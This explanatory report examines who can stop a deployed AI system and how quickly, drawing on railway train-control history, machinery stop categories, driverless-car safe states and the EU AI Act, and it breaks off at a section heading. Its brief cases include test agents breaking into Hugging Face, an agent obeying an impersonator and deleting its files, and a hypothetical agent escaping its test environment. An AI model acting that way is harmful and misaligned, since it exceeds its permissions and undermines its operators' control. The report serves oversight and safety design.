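# Who may command a deployed AI system to stop, and how fast

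## What it means for an outsider to stop an AI system

An emergency stop halts a process that is doing harm, or is about to, faster than its ordinary controls would. Refineries, escalators and trains have had such stops for generations. AI systems now place orders, move money, write to other people's databases and drive cars, and the people they can hurt often have no connection to the companies that run them. If an AI system is doing harm and you are not its owner, whom can you tell to stop it, and will it stop in time?

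As of the end of 2026, the evidence on whether harmful AI systems get stopped is mostly discouraging. For *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) had two language models from rival companies independently code 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and settled their disagreements by rules fixed beforehand. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 entries, and in 972 of those, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while the harm was going on. When something did stop it, it was usually an institution. Companies withdrew their products in 76 cases, agencies or courts gave orders in 99, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, which is what most people picture as a "kill switch", accounted for only 32. The catalogue probably overstates how often systems go unstopped, since a harm that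 someone quietly averted rarely gets a news report, but it would take a great many unreported successes to reverse those proportions.

### The terms

A *stop command* is an instruction to a running system to halt some or all of its activity. The *developer* builds the model and the *deployer* puts it to use, and they may be the same company. Everyone else is a *third party*, including bystanders, customers, the firm whose servers host the system, the fire brigade, and governments.

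*Stop authority* is the recognised right to give a stop command that others must obey. *Stop capability* is the technical means to make the system stop, and someone with no authority may hold it. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever controls the mechanism, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. In 632 of the incidents that continued unchecked, Perez judged that a stop was possible but that something necessary for it did not exist. Authority was missing more often than technology, with legal or institutional authority lacking in 506 of these incidents and technology in 126. The ratio depends on Perez's choice to treat deepfakes and similar content as a gap in the law. A reader who thinks the main problem is that nobody can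 reliably screen such content would count many of those cases as missing technology instead.

Anyone who can reach the red button at the foot of an escalator may press it in an emergency, so the people able to stop the escalator also have the authority to do so. But Perez recounts how, in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past the marked button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and the man died ten days later. This was a *missed stop*, a necessary stop that does not happen or comes too late. A *false stop* is one that nobody needed or that someone ordered without the right to do so. In one such case, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the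 owner's.

The *safe state* is the condition in which a stopped system does the least harm. For an escalator that means standing still, but a chemical plant that loses power abruptly may release gas that the running process had contained. *Stopping time* is the time from the start of the danger to the safe state. In the Boston case it was over twenty minutes, although the escalator needed almost none of that time to stop.

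### From detection to release

A stop passes through a chain of steps. Someone detects the danger, someone decides that it warrants a stop, the command goes out, the receiving end checks it, the system acts, and the safe state follows. Later someone gives the *release*, which is permission for the system to run again. Stopping time is the sum of everything before the release:

stopping time = detecting + deciding + sending + checking + acting

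A hypothetical case shows what takes time when an outsider tries to stop an AI system. A furniture maker reorders its parts through a purchasing agent, a program that uses another company's AI model to choose and place orders by itself. At six on a Friday evening, a fault keeps the agent from registering a small hinge supplier's confirmations. The agent treats each order as failed and places it again every minute, all night.

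At eight on Saturday morning a clerk at the supplier opens the queue and finds 840 orders. The supplier sees the damage before the furniture maker does, because the furniture maker's own screens show an agent working normally. The clerk can at least read the customer's name on the account, but outsiders often have no such clue. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 21 of 30 prominent agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven published stable identifiers that a website could verify, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI traced them to itself four days later. A victim can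 sometimes defend itself without knowing who operates an agent, but it cannot send the operator a stop command.

Next, someone has to decide whether to stop the system. The supplier has no authority over the furniture maker's software. Someone at the furniture maker presumably does, though the company may never have settled who. Duffus and May (2026) write in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?* that few banks could say who may stop a faulty AI system, and that in that case a kill switch may be of little use. Banks are closely supervised, so furniture makers have probably done no better.

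An outsider must also know whom to contact. Feldgoise and colleagues list what anyone ordering a shutdown must find out: where the incident originates, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who owns that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify afterwards that it worked. The clerk knows where the incident originates but has only a switchboard number, which nobody answers at weekends. The agent may well have a stop control, since Staufer and colleagues found one documented for 20 of their 30 agents, but that control is for the agent's user. Four agents that run on their own had no documented stop control, and on some business platforms the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A manager who takes the clerk's call might therefore have to halt the agents handling payroll reminders and customer replies along with the one dealing with hinges.

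Suppose the clerk reaches a manager at 9.30. The manager has to check the call, because a competitor could tell the same story to halt a rival's purchasing for the weekend. The check takes 15 minutes, and the agent has stopped by 9.50, with the tally at 950 orders.

Switching the agent off does not bring about the safe state. As Perez stresses, nothing done to a running agent undoes what it has already done outside its own environment, such as sending messages, placing orders and making payments. The safe state here would be roughly that no new orders go out, pending payments wait, the surplus orders are marked for cancellation, and the logs are kept so that someone can find the fault. The one genuine order should stand, because having no hinges on Monday would also harm the workshop. The furniture maker alone decides when to release the agent to buy again, even though the supplier would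 bear the cost of a second flood of orders.

The stopping time was 15 hours and 50 minutes, of which detection took 14 hours. A faster off-switch would have saved five minutes at most. An alarm at the supplier that went off at the tenth identical order would have saved nearly the whole night, but only if someone at the furniture maker had answered the phone at 6:10 on a Friday evening.

The supplier can refuse the orders without anyone's permission. Some shopping sites, including Amazon, already block AI agents, while others accept them, as Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported. eBay and other online businesses have been improvising policies to keep agents out, according to Gazetteer SF's *the internet is starting to look like 'complete anarchy'* (2026), and some users still find ways round them. Blocking is also imprecise. Parvez (2026), in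 *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that a site may turn an agent away for security reasons, by deliberate policy, or because its defences mistake the agent for a scraper, a program that copies a site's content in bulk. A block also protects only the supplier that imposes it, since the purchasing agent would still be running and might take its repeated order to the next hinge supplier on the list.

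### Four kinds of deployed system

An outsider's chance of getting a harmful AI system stopped depends heavily on what kind of system it is. The easiest to stop is a model that the developer runs on computers it owns or rents, with customers sending requests over the internet. A trained model is in essence a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs; running the model to produce an output is *inference*. If the weights stay on the developer's machines, the developer can halt all inference or cut off one customer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large providers to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The bill has not passed; its sponsor wants it passed before the new Congress sits, according to Broadband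 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The narrower measures work only if the provider can tell its users apart. Anthropic could not do this in June 2026, when a US government order to bar foreign nationals from two of its models led it to withdraw both from everyone.

An *agent* is an AI system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement, because it has direct access to tools such as browsers, file systems and outside services. The purchasing agent is an example. An agent has at least two parts, often run by different firms: a model that outputs requests for actions, and an ordinary program that holds the passwords and keys and carries out those requests. Perez finds this somewhat reassuring, since revoking a credential or cutting a connection will stop a conventional program whatever the model produces. But Perez also counts at least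 six places where someone would have to act: the model, the program's interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them and the power supply. Control over these is split among the model provider, the deployer, the cloud operator, the chip maker or a regulator, and the electricity utility or data centre. Acting at only one place doesn't guarantee that the whole system halts. If the model stops, instructions already issued may still go through, and if one tool becomes unavailable, the program may retry or find another route.

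Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which leaves no central machine to switch off and puts each copy under the control of whoever runs it. The British industry body NEPIC, in *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, observes that a kill switch on a local device needs some form of outside access and works only if the user doesn't disable it. Proposed laws also tend not to cover copies outside the developer's control. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a full shutdown to cover only those derivatives of a model that the developer still controlled, and the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives targets companies that offer a model through a programming interface or a hosted service. Compliance is hard to verify even when an order names one known holder, because weights copy quickly and further training can make a descendant difficult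 to recognise. Perez notes that when the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete its face-recognition models, the proof of deletion was the company's own sworn statement. An outsider can still stop a particular copy through the person running it or the firm hosting it, but no single command can stop every copy.

A driverless car, or any other machine that acts in the physical world, is simpler in one respect, because it is in one place and people can see it. But it has mass and speed, and halting in a tunnel or across a tram line may be worse than driving on. Outsiders have stopped such machines one at a time and many at once. In San Francisco in 2022 a police officer stopped a robotaxi belonging to the company Cruise, and the car then allegedly pulled away. A year later California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers, after one of them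 had dragged a pedestrian. For machines, missing technology is often a bigger problem than missing authority. Among the incidents in which Perez found a stop possible but absent, the technology was missing in 51 of the 64 that involved physical harm, and in 30 of the 35 that involved systems acting on their own. The first figure is not only about machines, since 18 of the 51 cases concern chatbots and other conversational systems, mostly in connection with self-harm or bad medical advice. The second figure covers mostly vehicles and robots, with only six software agents.

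This report uses railways as a comparison throughout because, for about a century, they have had equipment that can override the driver and stop a train, rules on who may signal a stop, and inquiries into stops that failed. The comparison is weakest when a model runs as many copies. A train is a single object, but a model may have thousands of copies running, and stopping one leaves the rest running.

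## How railways came to stop trains automatically

A railway signal shows the driver when to stop, but it cannot apply the brakes. On a railway with only signals, a driver who dozes off, misreads a signal or cannot see it in fog will carry on past it, and people outside the cab can do little about it. Over the twentieth century, American railways installed equipment that could brake a train when the driver did not, largely because the government required it despite objections that the equipment was costly and immature. Lawmakers who want to require shutdown controls in AI systems can expect the same objections.

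### The first compulsory train stops

On 30 June 1906, Congress directed the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which then regulated American railways, to investigate signals and "appliances for the automatic control of railway trains". It did not give the ICC the power to order such equipment until 1920. A 1910 law compelled railways to report accidents, and over the next decade they reported more than 16,500 head-on and rear-end collisions, with 3,089 deaths, according to a history in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Rear-End Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988).

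On 13 June 1922 the ICC ordered 49 railroads to install automatic train stop or train control by 1 January 1925, each on at least one passenger division, roughly the stretch of line that one locomotive worked. (The NTSB's history dates the order to 10 January, when the ICC had only proposed it.) *I. C. C. Modifies Train Control Order* (1924), in the trade journal *Railway Signaling*, gives the ICC's reasoning. Between 1911 and March 1922 the ICC had investigated 80 collisions on lines that already had automatic signals. These collisions killed 416 people, and all were due at least indirectly to drivers who missed or disobeyed a signal. More signals of the same kind would probably not have prevented the deaths.

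Most of the equipment that followed worked only at signals. A device called an inductor sat beside the track at each one. When the signal showed stop or caution, the inductor's circuit was open, and a receiver on the passing locomotive started a full brake application. The driver could prevent this by opening a valve by hand, which showed that he was awake and had seen the signal. On some railroads, the driver and the fireman had to open valves on opposite sides of the cab at the same time. If nobody responded in time, the brakes stayed on until the train stopped.

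The ICC had at first prohibited that valve on simple train stops because it brought back the human judgement that the device was meant to remove. The railroads wanted it restored, arguing that braking a long freight train automatically could itself be dangerous, and the employees' representatives agreed. Two railroads had used the valve since 1914 and 1917 with no known harm to safety, but this was weak evidence about a feature that would fail only rarely. In July 1924 the ICC agreed to allow the valve. A driver could then cancel the automatic stop, and as the NTSB later pointed out, safety again depended on what he did next.

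A train stop of this kind also gave no protection between signals. If a train passed a clear signal and another then moved onto the track ahead, the first train's driver had no way of knowing. Automatic train control (ATC) addressed this by working continuously. In July 1923, the Pennsylvania Railroad began testing a version that sent signal information through the rails to the locomotive. Equipment on board checked the train's speed against the limit for the current signal and braked if the driver failed to slow down. The system failed 368 times in the nine months to March 1924, not counting a very few more dangerous failures in which it wrongly indicated a clear line.

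Such figures helped the railroads argue that the technology was still experimental. The ICC disagreed and found that many of them had not pursued the work "with due diligence". It had already judged one design practicable, a trackside ramp that touched a contact on the locomotive, but many railroads declined to install it because they expected something better. In January 1924 the ICC tried to widen the mandate by adding 45 railroads and requiring 47 of the original 49 to equip a second division. After 88 railroads petitioned against the new order, the ICC exempted three of the 45 added railroads and suspended the order for the other 42.

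### Slower trains instead of train stops

By the end of the 1920s the Pennsylvania Railroad had concluded that cab signals were enough. These repeat the trackside signal inside the cab but leave the braking to the driver. In 1931 the ICC allowed the company to run locomotives without train stops on lines where the 1922 order had required them.

On 17 June 1947 the ICC changed its approach and based the requirement on speed. *Signaling Order Issued by ICC*, in *Railway Signaling*, reported that any line where trains ran at 80 mph or more had to have automatic train stop, train control or continuous cab signals, with the last installations due by the end of 1952. Passenger trains ran that fast on about 33,000 miles of track, of which only about 6,600 had any of the three. The ICC pointed out that a railroad could avoid the requirement by slowing its trains. The 79 mph limit still common on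 American passenger lines comes from this rule.

Requiring the safeguard only for fast trains let each company weigh the expense against the value of speed. But a railroad could also comply by installing only cab signals, which would not stop a train if its driver ignored them.

After the Second World War, passenger traffic declined, highways took revenue from the railroads, and the ICC let the railroads remove many of the systems they had installed, according to *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). The FRA, which took over the ICC's safety work in 1967, concluded that removing the systems had allowed collisions to continue.

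### The collision at Chase

On 4 January 1987, three coupled locomotives of the freight company Conrail left Baltimore on track owned by Amtrak, the national passenger railroad. Near Chase, Maryland, four tracks narrowed to two before a bridge, and the signals gave priority to an Amtrak train approaching from behind on the next track with about 660 passengers. The Conrail driver, whom the NTSB found to be impaired by marijuana, saw the stop signal too late. He braked from about 64 mph, ran through the switch and stopped in front of the passenger train, which had been travelling at 120 to 125 mph. The collision killed 16 people and injured 174.

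The Conrail locomotives had cab signals but no equipment to brake the train if the driver ignored them. Someone had muted the whistle that should have alerted him, and the crew had skipped the required test before departure. In a letter the same year, the NTSB said that automatic train control on the Conrail locomotive would probably have prevented the collision.

ATC was missing because of decisions several organisations made over nine years. In 1978, after a collision at Seabrook, Maryland, the NTSB recommended that Amtrak require ATC on every train using the Northeast Corridor, its line between Washington and Boston. Amtrak proposed this to the FRA in 1979. The other companies using the track objected to the cost, and Conrail argued, much as the railroads had in 1924, that heavy automatic braking could derail freight trains. The FRA approved the plan in December 1980 on condition that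 freight locomotives delay the braking by 30 to 50 seconds, but Amtrak then replaced the plan with one that left out ATC. In 1981 Conrail replaced its electric freight locomotives, which had ATC, with diesels that lacked it.

The NTSB accepted an operating rule as a substitute and closed its recommendation in 1982. Amtrak later relaxed the rule without telling the NTSB. By then Amtrak knew that some trains on its line lacked ATC, but it maintained that excluding them would significantly disrupt service. A cloud company that hosts other firms' AI agents could be in a similar position, able to require a stop control but reluctant to turn away customers without one.

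After Chase, Congress itself required every train on the corridor's main line to have ATC after 1 April 1990, and let the government extend the deadline by three months at most. The law did not apply to the rest of the national network.

### Chatsworth and the 2008 Act

The NTSB had pressed for automatic protection since 1970, after a head-on collision near Darien, Connecticut, killed four people. It put the subject on its first list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990 and kept it on the list until 2008. The FRA favoured the technology but repeatedly told Congress that the safety benefits were too small to justify a mandate. It spent about $40 million on prototypes and in 2005 issued a performance standard meant to encourage voluntary installation. The prototypes mostly worked, but the railroads judged a national system too expensive.

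In January 2005 a freight train at Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a wrongly set switch and hit a parked train. A ruptured tank car released about 60 tons of chlorine, and nine people died. On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal near Chatsworth in Los Angeles and collided head-on with a Union Pacific freight train. The NTSB's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12* records 25 deaths, including the Metrolink driver's, and 102 injured passengers taken to hospital. The driver had been sending text messages. The NTSB said a contributing factor was the lack of a positive train control (PTC) system, which would have stopped the train short of the signal.

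President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days later, on 16 October 2008. It required PTC by 31 December 2015 on main lines with intercity or commuter passenger trains, with limited exceptions. It also covered the largest freight companies' lines that carried at least five million gross tons a year and any amount of material that is poisonous to inhale. Congress had been working on the mandate for longer than those 34 days. A bill with a PTC mandate had passed the House in October 2007 and, in amended form, the Senate in August 2008, and the two chambers were still settling the final text when the Chatsworth collision happened.

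### How positive train control works

A PTC system has three main parts. The back office holds the speed limits and the dispatcher's permission for each train, including how far it may go, and sends these to the locomotive by radio. Trackside units report what the signals show and how the switches are set. The onboard computer combines all this with the train's position, which it works out from satellite navigation and a stored map of the track.

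The computer then calculates a *braking curve*, the highest speed at each point from which the train can still stop in time. With a steady deceleration *a* on level track, a train that must stop within a distance *d* can travel no faster than

*v* = √(2*ad*)

so the permitted speed falls as the train gets closer. Real software also allows for the train's weight, the gradient and the delay before the brakes take hold, and it adds a safety margin. If the train is heading for a violation, the computer warns the driver. If the driver does not slow down enough, it applies the brakes. An early train stop reacted as the train passed the signal, but PTC is meant to halt the train before it gets there. The driver still drives, but a dispatcher who may be hundreds of miles away sets the limit and the equipment enforces it.

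The size of the safety margin matters commercially. Roskind (2009), a Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) economist, warned in *Positive Train Control Systems Regulatory Impact Analysis* that more conservative braking calculations could reduce the number of trains a line can carry. Railroads also need federal approval to change these calculations. In July 2025 the Southern California agency that runs Metrolink requested approval to modify its braking algorithm, and the FRA invited public comment.

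METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020) lists the four kinds of accident that PTC is designed to prevent:

- collisions between trains
- derailments caused by excessive speed
- trains entering established work zones
- trains running through switches left in the wrong position

Many railway accidents are not on that list. PTC cannot keep a car off a level crossing or a trespasser off the line, and a failed wheel can derail a train that is running within every limit. In a 1999 report, an advisory committee treated better warnings at level crossings as an optional extra.

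PTC also gives only partial protection at *restricted speed*, when a driver must go slowly enough to stop short of anything on the track ahead. The equipment can cap the speed, but the driver must spot the obstacle. The 2010 rule did not require systems to locate the end of a train, an omission that Roskind lists among the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA's) measures to limit costs. The FRA's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) describes seven recent accidents in which crews broke the restricted-speed rules, and it emphasizes trains running in PTC's restricted mode.

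### Costs of twenty times the safety benefits

The FRA had to estimate the costs and benefits of its 2010 rule, and it found that the costs would far exceed the benefits. Roskind's figures cover 20 years and discount future sums to present values at two rates, because a dollar spent or saved later is worth less than one today.

| 20-year present value | At 7 per cent | At 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
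| Expected cost | $9.55 billion | $13.21 billion |
| Cost under low-cost assumptions | $6.73 billion | $9.34 billion |
| Cost under high-cost assumptions | $16.25 billion | $22.54 billion |
| Railway safety benefits | $440 million | $674 million |

The expected cost is about 20 times the safety benefit at either rate, and even in the low-cost case it is about 14 or 15 times the benefit. More than half of the expected cost is maintenance, so cheaper installation alone would not have brought the cost down to the level of the benefit. The benefits include avoiding deaths, injuries, property damage, train delays and evacuations.

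Roskind also considered business benefits, such as moving freight from road to rail and saving fuel by pacing trains. If these materialised, total benefits might match costs within 20 years at the lower discount rate and within 25 at the higher one. But the railroads would have to invest more to get these business benefits, and nobody had yet shown that the necessary refinements were feasible.

The rule went ahead because Congress had already decided that the protection was worth the money, and the 2008 Act gave the Federal Railroad Administration no latitude to drop it. The agency could still soften the details, and it exempted some passenger routes with little freight traffic. Its *Positive Train Control Systems (RRR)* (2012) later made it easier to leave out lines with neither passenger trains nor the most toxic cargo. A compulsory stop for AI systems could look just as poor in a cost-benefit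 analysis, since every operator would pay for it every year while the benefit would come from preventing accidents that may be rare.

### From the 2015 deadline to completion

The railroads did not meet the original deadline. In 2015 Congress moved it to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for companies that had made enough progress. Almost all of them took the extra two years, according to a 2020 review by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The Federal Railroad Administration's testimony *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019) reports that PTC was in operation on about 50,300 of nearly 58,000 required route miles by the end of June 2019.

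The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, that positive train control (PTC) was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. The law covered 41 railroads by then, 28 of them commuter lines, according to AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*.

There is little evidence of what PTC has achieved since then. *Rail Safety and Opportunities for Progress* credits it with helping to reduce the most catastrophic types of accident, and reports that train accidents per million train-miles have fallen 31 per cent since 2005 and 13 per cent since 2023. But those rates include many accidents that PTC does not address. The first period also began 15 years before the system was complete, and the second began after PTC was running on every required line. A better test would compare the four kinds of accident PTC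 is meant to prevent on the same lines before and after installation. Even that might take many years to give a clear answer, because the worst of these accidents are rare.

Federal rule changes in 2025 and 2026 have mostly concerned paperwork. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Repealing a Redundant Reporting Requirement* (2025) removed a twice-yearly performance report that duplicated a quarterly one, which railroads must still file. The agency's *Administrative Updates to the Rules, Standards, and Instructions* (2025) corrected details such as addresses. In June 2026 the Surface Transportation Board, the railways' economic regulator, stopped requiring the largest railroads to report separately on certain PTC spending. None of these changed what the equipment must do. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024), a more substantial proposal, concerns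 what happens when PTC is temporarily not working.

### Why it took so long

Accidents clearly mattered, but they seem to have had the most effect when a proposal was already pending. The ICC cited the number of deaths to justify its 1922 order, and the FRA attributes the 2008 Act partly to the accidents at Graniteville and Chatsworth. The PTC bill was already well advanced before Chatsworth, however, and the accidents at Darien and Seabrook led only to recommendations.

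PTC was completed fifty years after the NTSB first requested a study, and in between the country had fewer automatic stops than it once had. The technology can't explain all of that delay. On the Northeast Corridor, the law required ATC within little more than three years of the Chase collision, although most passenger trains there already had some form of automatic braking.

Interoperability is a weaker explanation for the delay. Trains often run over other companies' track, so one railroad's locomotives must work with another's equipment. The Federal Railroad Administration acknowledges that common standards "proved elusive" in a joint programme before 2008, but it names cost as the main barrier in that period. After 2008 interoperability became a large part of the work, and METRO Magazine mentions coordination among nearly 100 host and tenant railroads. This probably added to the delay,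 though the GAO pointed to problems with software and vendors when it reviewed the final stage.

The four major freight railroads had settled on one supplier's core technology by the time Congress began considering the PTC bill, and they worked to make their systems more compatible as the bill advanced. So the prospect of a mandate may have helped produce the common standard. If so, a legislature does not have to wait for AI companies to agree on a shared stop command before requiring one, but it should expect the first deadline to slip.

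## Choosing what the system does when it stops

An automatic train stop always leaves the train standing still with its brakes on. On a signalled line that is usually safe, because the signals hold back the train behind. Stopping an AI system can leave it in many different states, and some of them do more harm than the fault that prompted the stop. Its designers have to choose a safe state before anyone gives a stop command, since nobody will have time to work one out in an emergency. Makers of industrial machinery and driverless cars have already faced this choice, and much of their reasoning applies to AI systems.

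### Stop categories for machinery

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* explains them for users of the company's robots:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

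The risk assessment and the machine's function determine which stop category a manufacturer must provide, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*. Categories 0 and 1 are both acceptable in an emergency. *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor maker wenglor, restricts category 2 to changes of operating mode, presumably because a machine that still has power can start moving again if its controller malfunctions.

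Category 0 has the fewest ways to go wrong, because cutting the power doesn't depend on the control system. But it suits only machines that are stable without power. A walking robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its motors, so it falls over when the power is cut, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. With a category 1 stop, it can crouch first and lose power once it is on the ground. But the crouch needs working motors and balance software and may fail if either is faulty, so the choice between the two categories depends largely on how much of the machine you still trust.

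Whoever sets up the robot makes that choice, so the person pressing the button doesn't have to. The robot maker ABB's *Safety manual for robot* describes emergency-stop inputs that can be set to trigger either category 0 or category 1. A visitor to the factory can therefore stop the robot correctly without knowing anything about robots. An outsider who wants to stop an AI system needs the same arrangement, because they will rarely know which of its functions other people depend on.

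### The minimal risk condition of driverless cars

Engineers of driverless cars call their safe state the *minimal risk condition*. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) takes its definition from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary. Under that definition, a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be completed. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from Britain's national standards body, adds that the condition is stable and stopped. Under either definition, the vehicle may still be at some risk, but less than if it had carried on.

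Where a vehicle should stop depends on the road and on what has gone wrong. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might steer onto the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) might best stop where it is. The shuttle can no longer properly detect what is ahead, and an abrupt stop at its speed endangers few people.

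Stopping immediately can be the worst option for a self-driving car in a tunnel. The stopped car blocks a lane where drivers behind it may have little room to avoid it, and in a fire it obstructs both escaping people and fire engines. If the car can still detect its surroundings and steer, it should normally drive out before stopping. Otherwise, stopping in the tunnel may be the best remaining option.

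People disagree about whether a stop in a live traffic lane counts as a "minimal risk condition". The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) treats a stop on a wide shoulder with the hazard lights on as the ordinary case, and distinguishes the condition a driving feature should be able to reach from the one it actually reaches when something goes wrong. A highly automated feature that cannot reach the first has failed, but it should still reduce the risk as far as it can. ISO (2024) classifies several manoeuvres for reaching a minimal risk condition, the simplest being a straight stop and a stop within the lane, and sets out principles for deciding which of them the situation allows. A designer therefore needs a ranked list of stopped states, so that the system can fall back on a cruder one when it cannot reach a better one.

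### Equivalents for AI systems

Stopping software partway through a task can cause damage, even though software has no momentum. Suppose an agent is moving customer records between two databases by copying each batch and then deleting the original. If its credentials are revoked between the two steps, that batch remains in both databases. If the agent was badly designed and deletes first, the batch is lost. Revoking credentials at once resembles a category 0 stop, and letting the agent finish the current batch first resembles category 1. Pausing the agent with its credentials intact resembles category 2, which is convenient for maintenance but a poor choice if the agent is the danger.

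An orderly finish, like the robot's crouch, relies on parts that may be faulty. It is safer for the ordinary program around the model to complete or cancel the batch by fixed rules, without calling the model. An agent that is leaking the records should not finish the batch.

The main options for stopping an AI system, roughly from narrow to broad, look like this:

| Action | Who can usually take it | What else it disrupts |
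|---|---|---|
| Slow the rate of actions | Deployer or developer | The system's legitimate work, which takes longer |
| Disable one capability, such as payments | Deployer, or the firm running that tool | Other tasks that need the capability |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | Deployer, or the service that issued them | The agent's other tasks, and any program sharing the credentials |
| Suspend an account | Developer or platform | All of one customer's agents and users |
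| Stop inference | Developer, or the firm hosting the model | Every customer of the model, until it resumes |
| Shut down the model | Developer, or the firm hosting the model | Every customer, usually for longer |
| Disconnect chips or a data centre | Cloud or data-centre operator | Other models and unrelated services on the same machines |

Some commercial products already offer several levels of shutdown. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The measures in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act are also graduated. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the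 world and advises organisations to plan for one.

Feldgoise and colleagues arrange such measures by *intervention level*, from the hardware and buildings that run a system up to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has one or more intervention owners and offers both targeted and broad options. On the network, an owner can block one address or cut the connections among many. In a data centre, an owner can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The level alone therefore does not determine how much damage a measure does. For example, disconnecting one chip might inconvenience fewer people than suspending a large customer's account.

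Within a level, though, broader actions tend to cause more collateral damage because they affect more people who have nothing to do with the incident. Suppose 1 of the 2,000 customers using a model is running a harmful agent. Suspending that customer's account interrupts one business, stopping all inference on the model interrupts all 2,000, and disconnecting the data centre also interrupts everyone who rents computers there for other purposes. The number of customers interrupted is only a rough guide to harm, since one of them may be a hospital.

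A broader shutdown isn't always more effective. If the developer spreads requests over several sites, disconnecting one data centre may take hundreds of unrelated services offline while the harmful agent keeps running at another site. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists finer controls for data centres, including kill switches in individual chips and limits on the connections between them. These help in an emergency only if the operator knows which chips are doing the harmful work.

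Feldgoise and colleagues argue that the breadth of the response should depend on the type of incident. Blocking a criminal's internet address or access to the model may be enough to stop them from misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped from its test environment without the deployer's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, coordinated among their owners. Heavy collateral damage may then be justified, because nobody knows where to aim a narrower measure.

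### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires a stop control for *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI used in certain sensitive fields and regulated products. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people assigned to oversee such a system be able to intervene in its operation, or to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state. A button that only cuts the power would therefore not comply if cutting the power were dangerous.

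The duty falls mainly on the *provider*, the Act's term for roughly what this field calls the developer. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 14 does not set a stopping time or define a safe state. The button it describes is for the deployer's own overseers, and outsiders such as patients, neighbours or suppliers have no right under the article to press it.

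The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk, even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. A deployer that depends on the system can suspend use safely only if it has another way to do the work.

In its guidance on human oversight, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) advises that a system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan for restoring whatever process the system supported. The guidance isn't binding, and "immediate" is stricter than Article 14, which requires only a halt in a safe state. One of AESIA's examples is a smart insulin pump, for which a doctor must approve each dose the AI proposes. Stopping the AI at once prevents a bad proposal, but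 the patient still needs insulin, so the stop is safe only with a continuity plan.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. The current dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as handling emergency calls
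- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I
- 2 August 2030 for providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities

Other systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For machinery, the amendment instead requires the European Commission to add high-risk AI requirements that reflect those of the AI Act to the EU's machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The rules on stopping the AI in an AI-controlled robot will therefore be in the same law as the rules on stopping the machine.

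### What technical standards add

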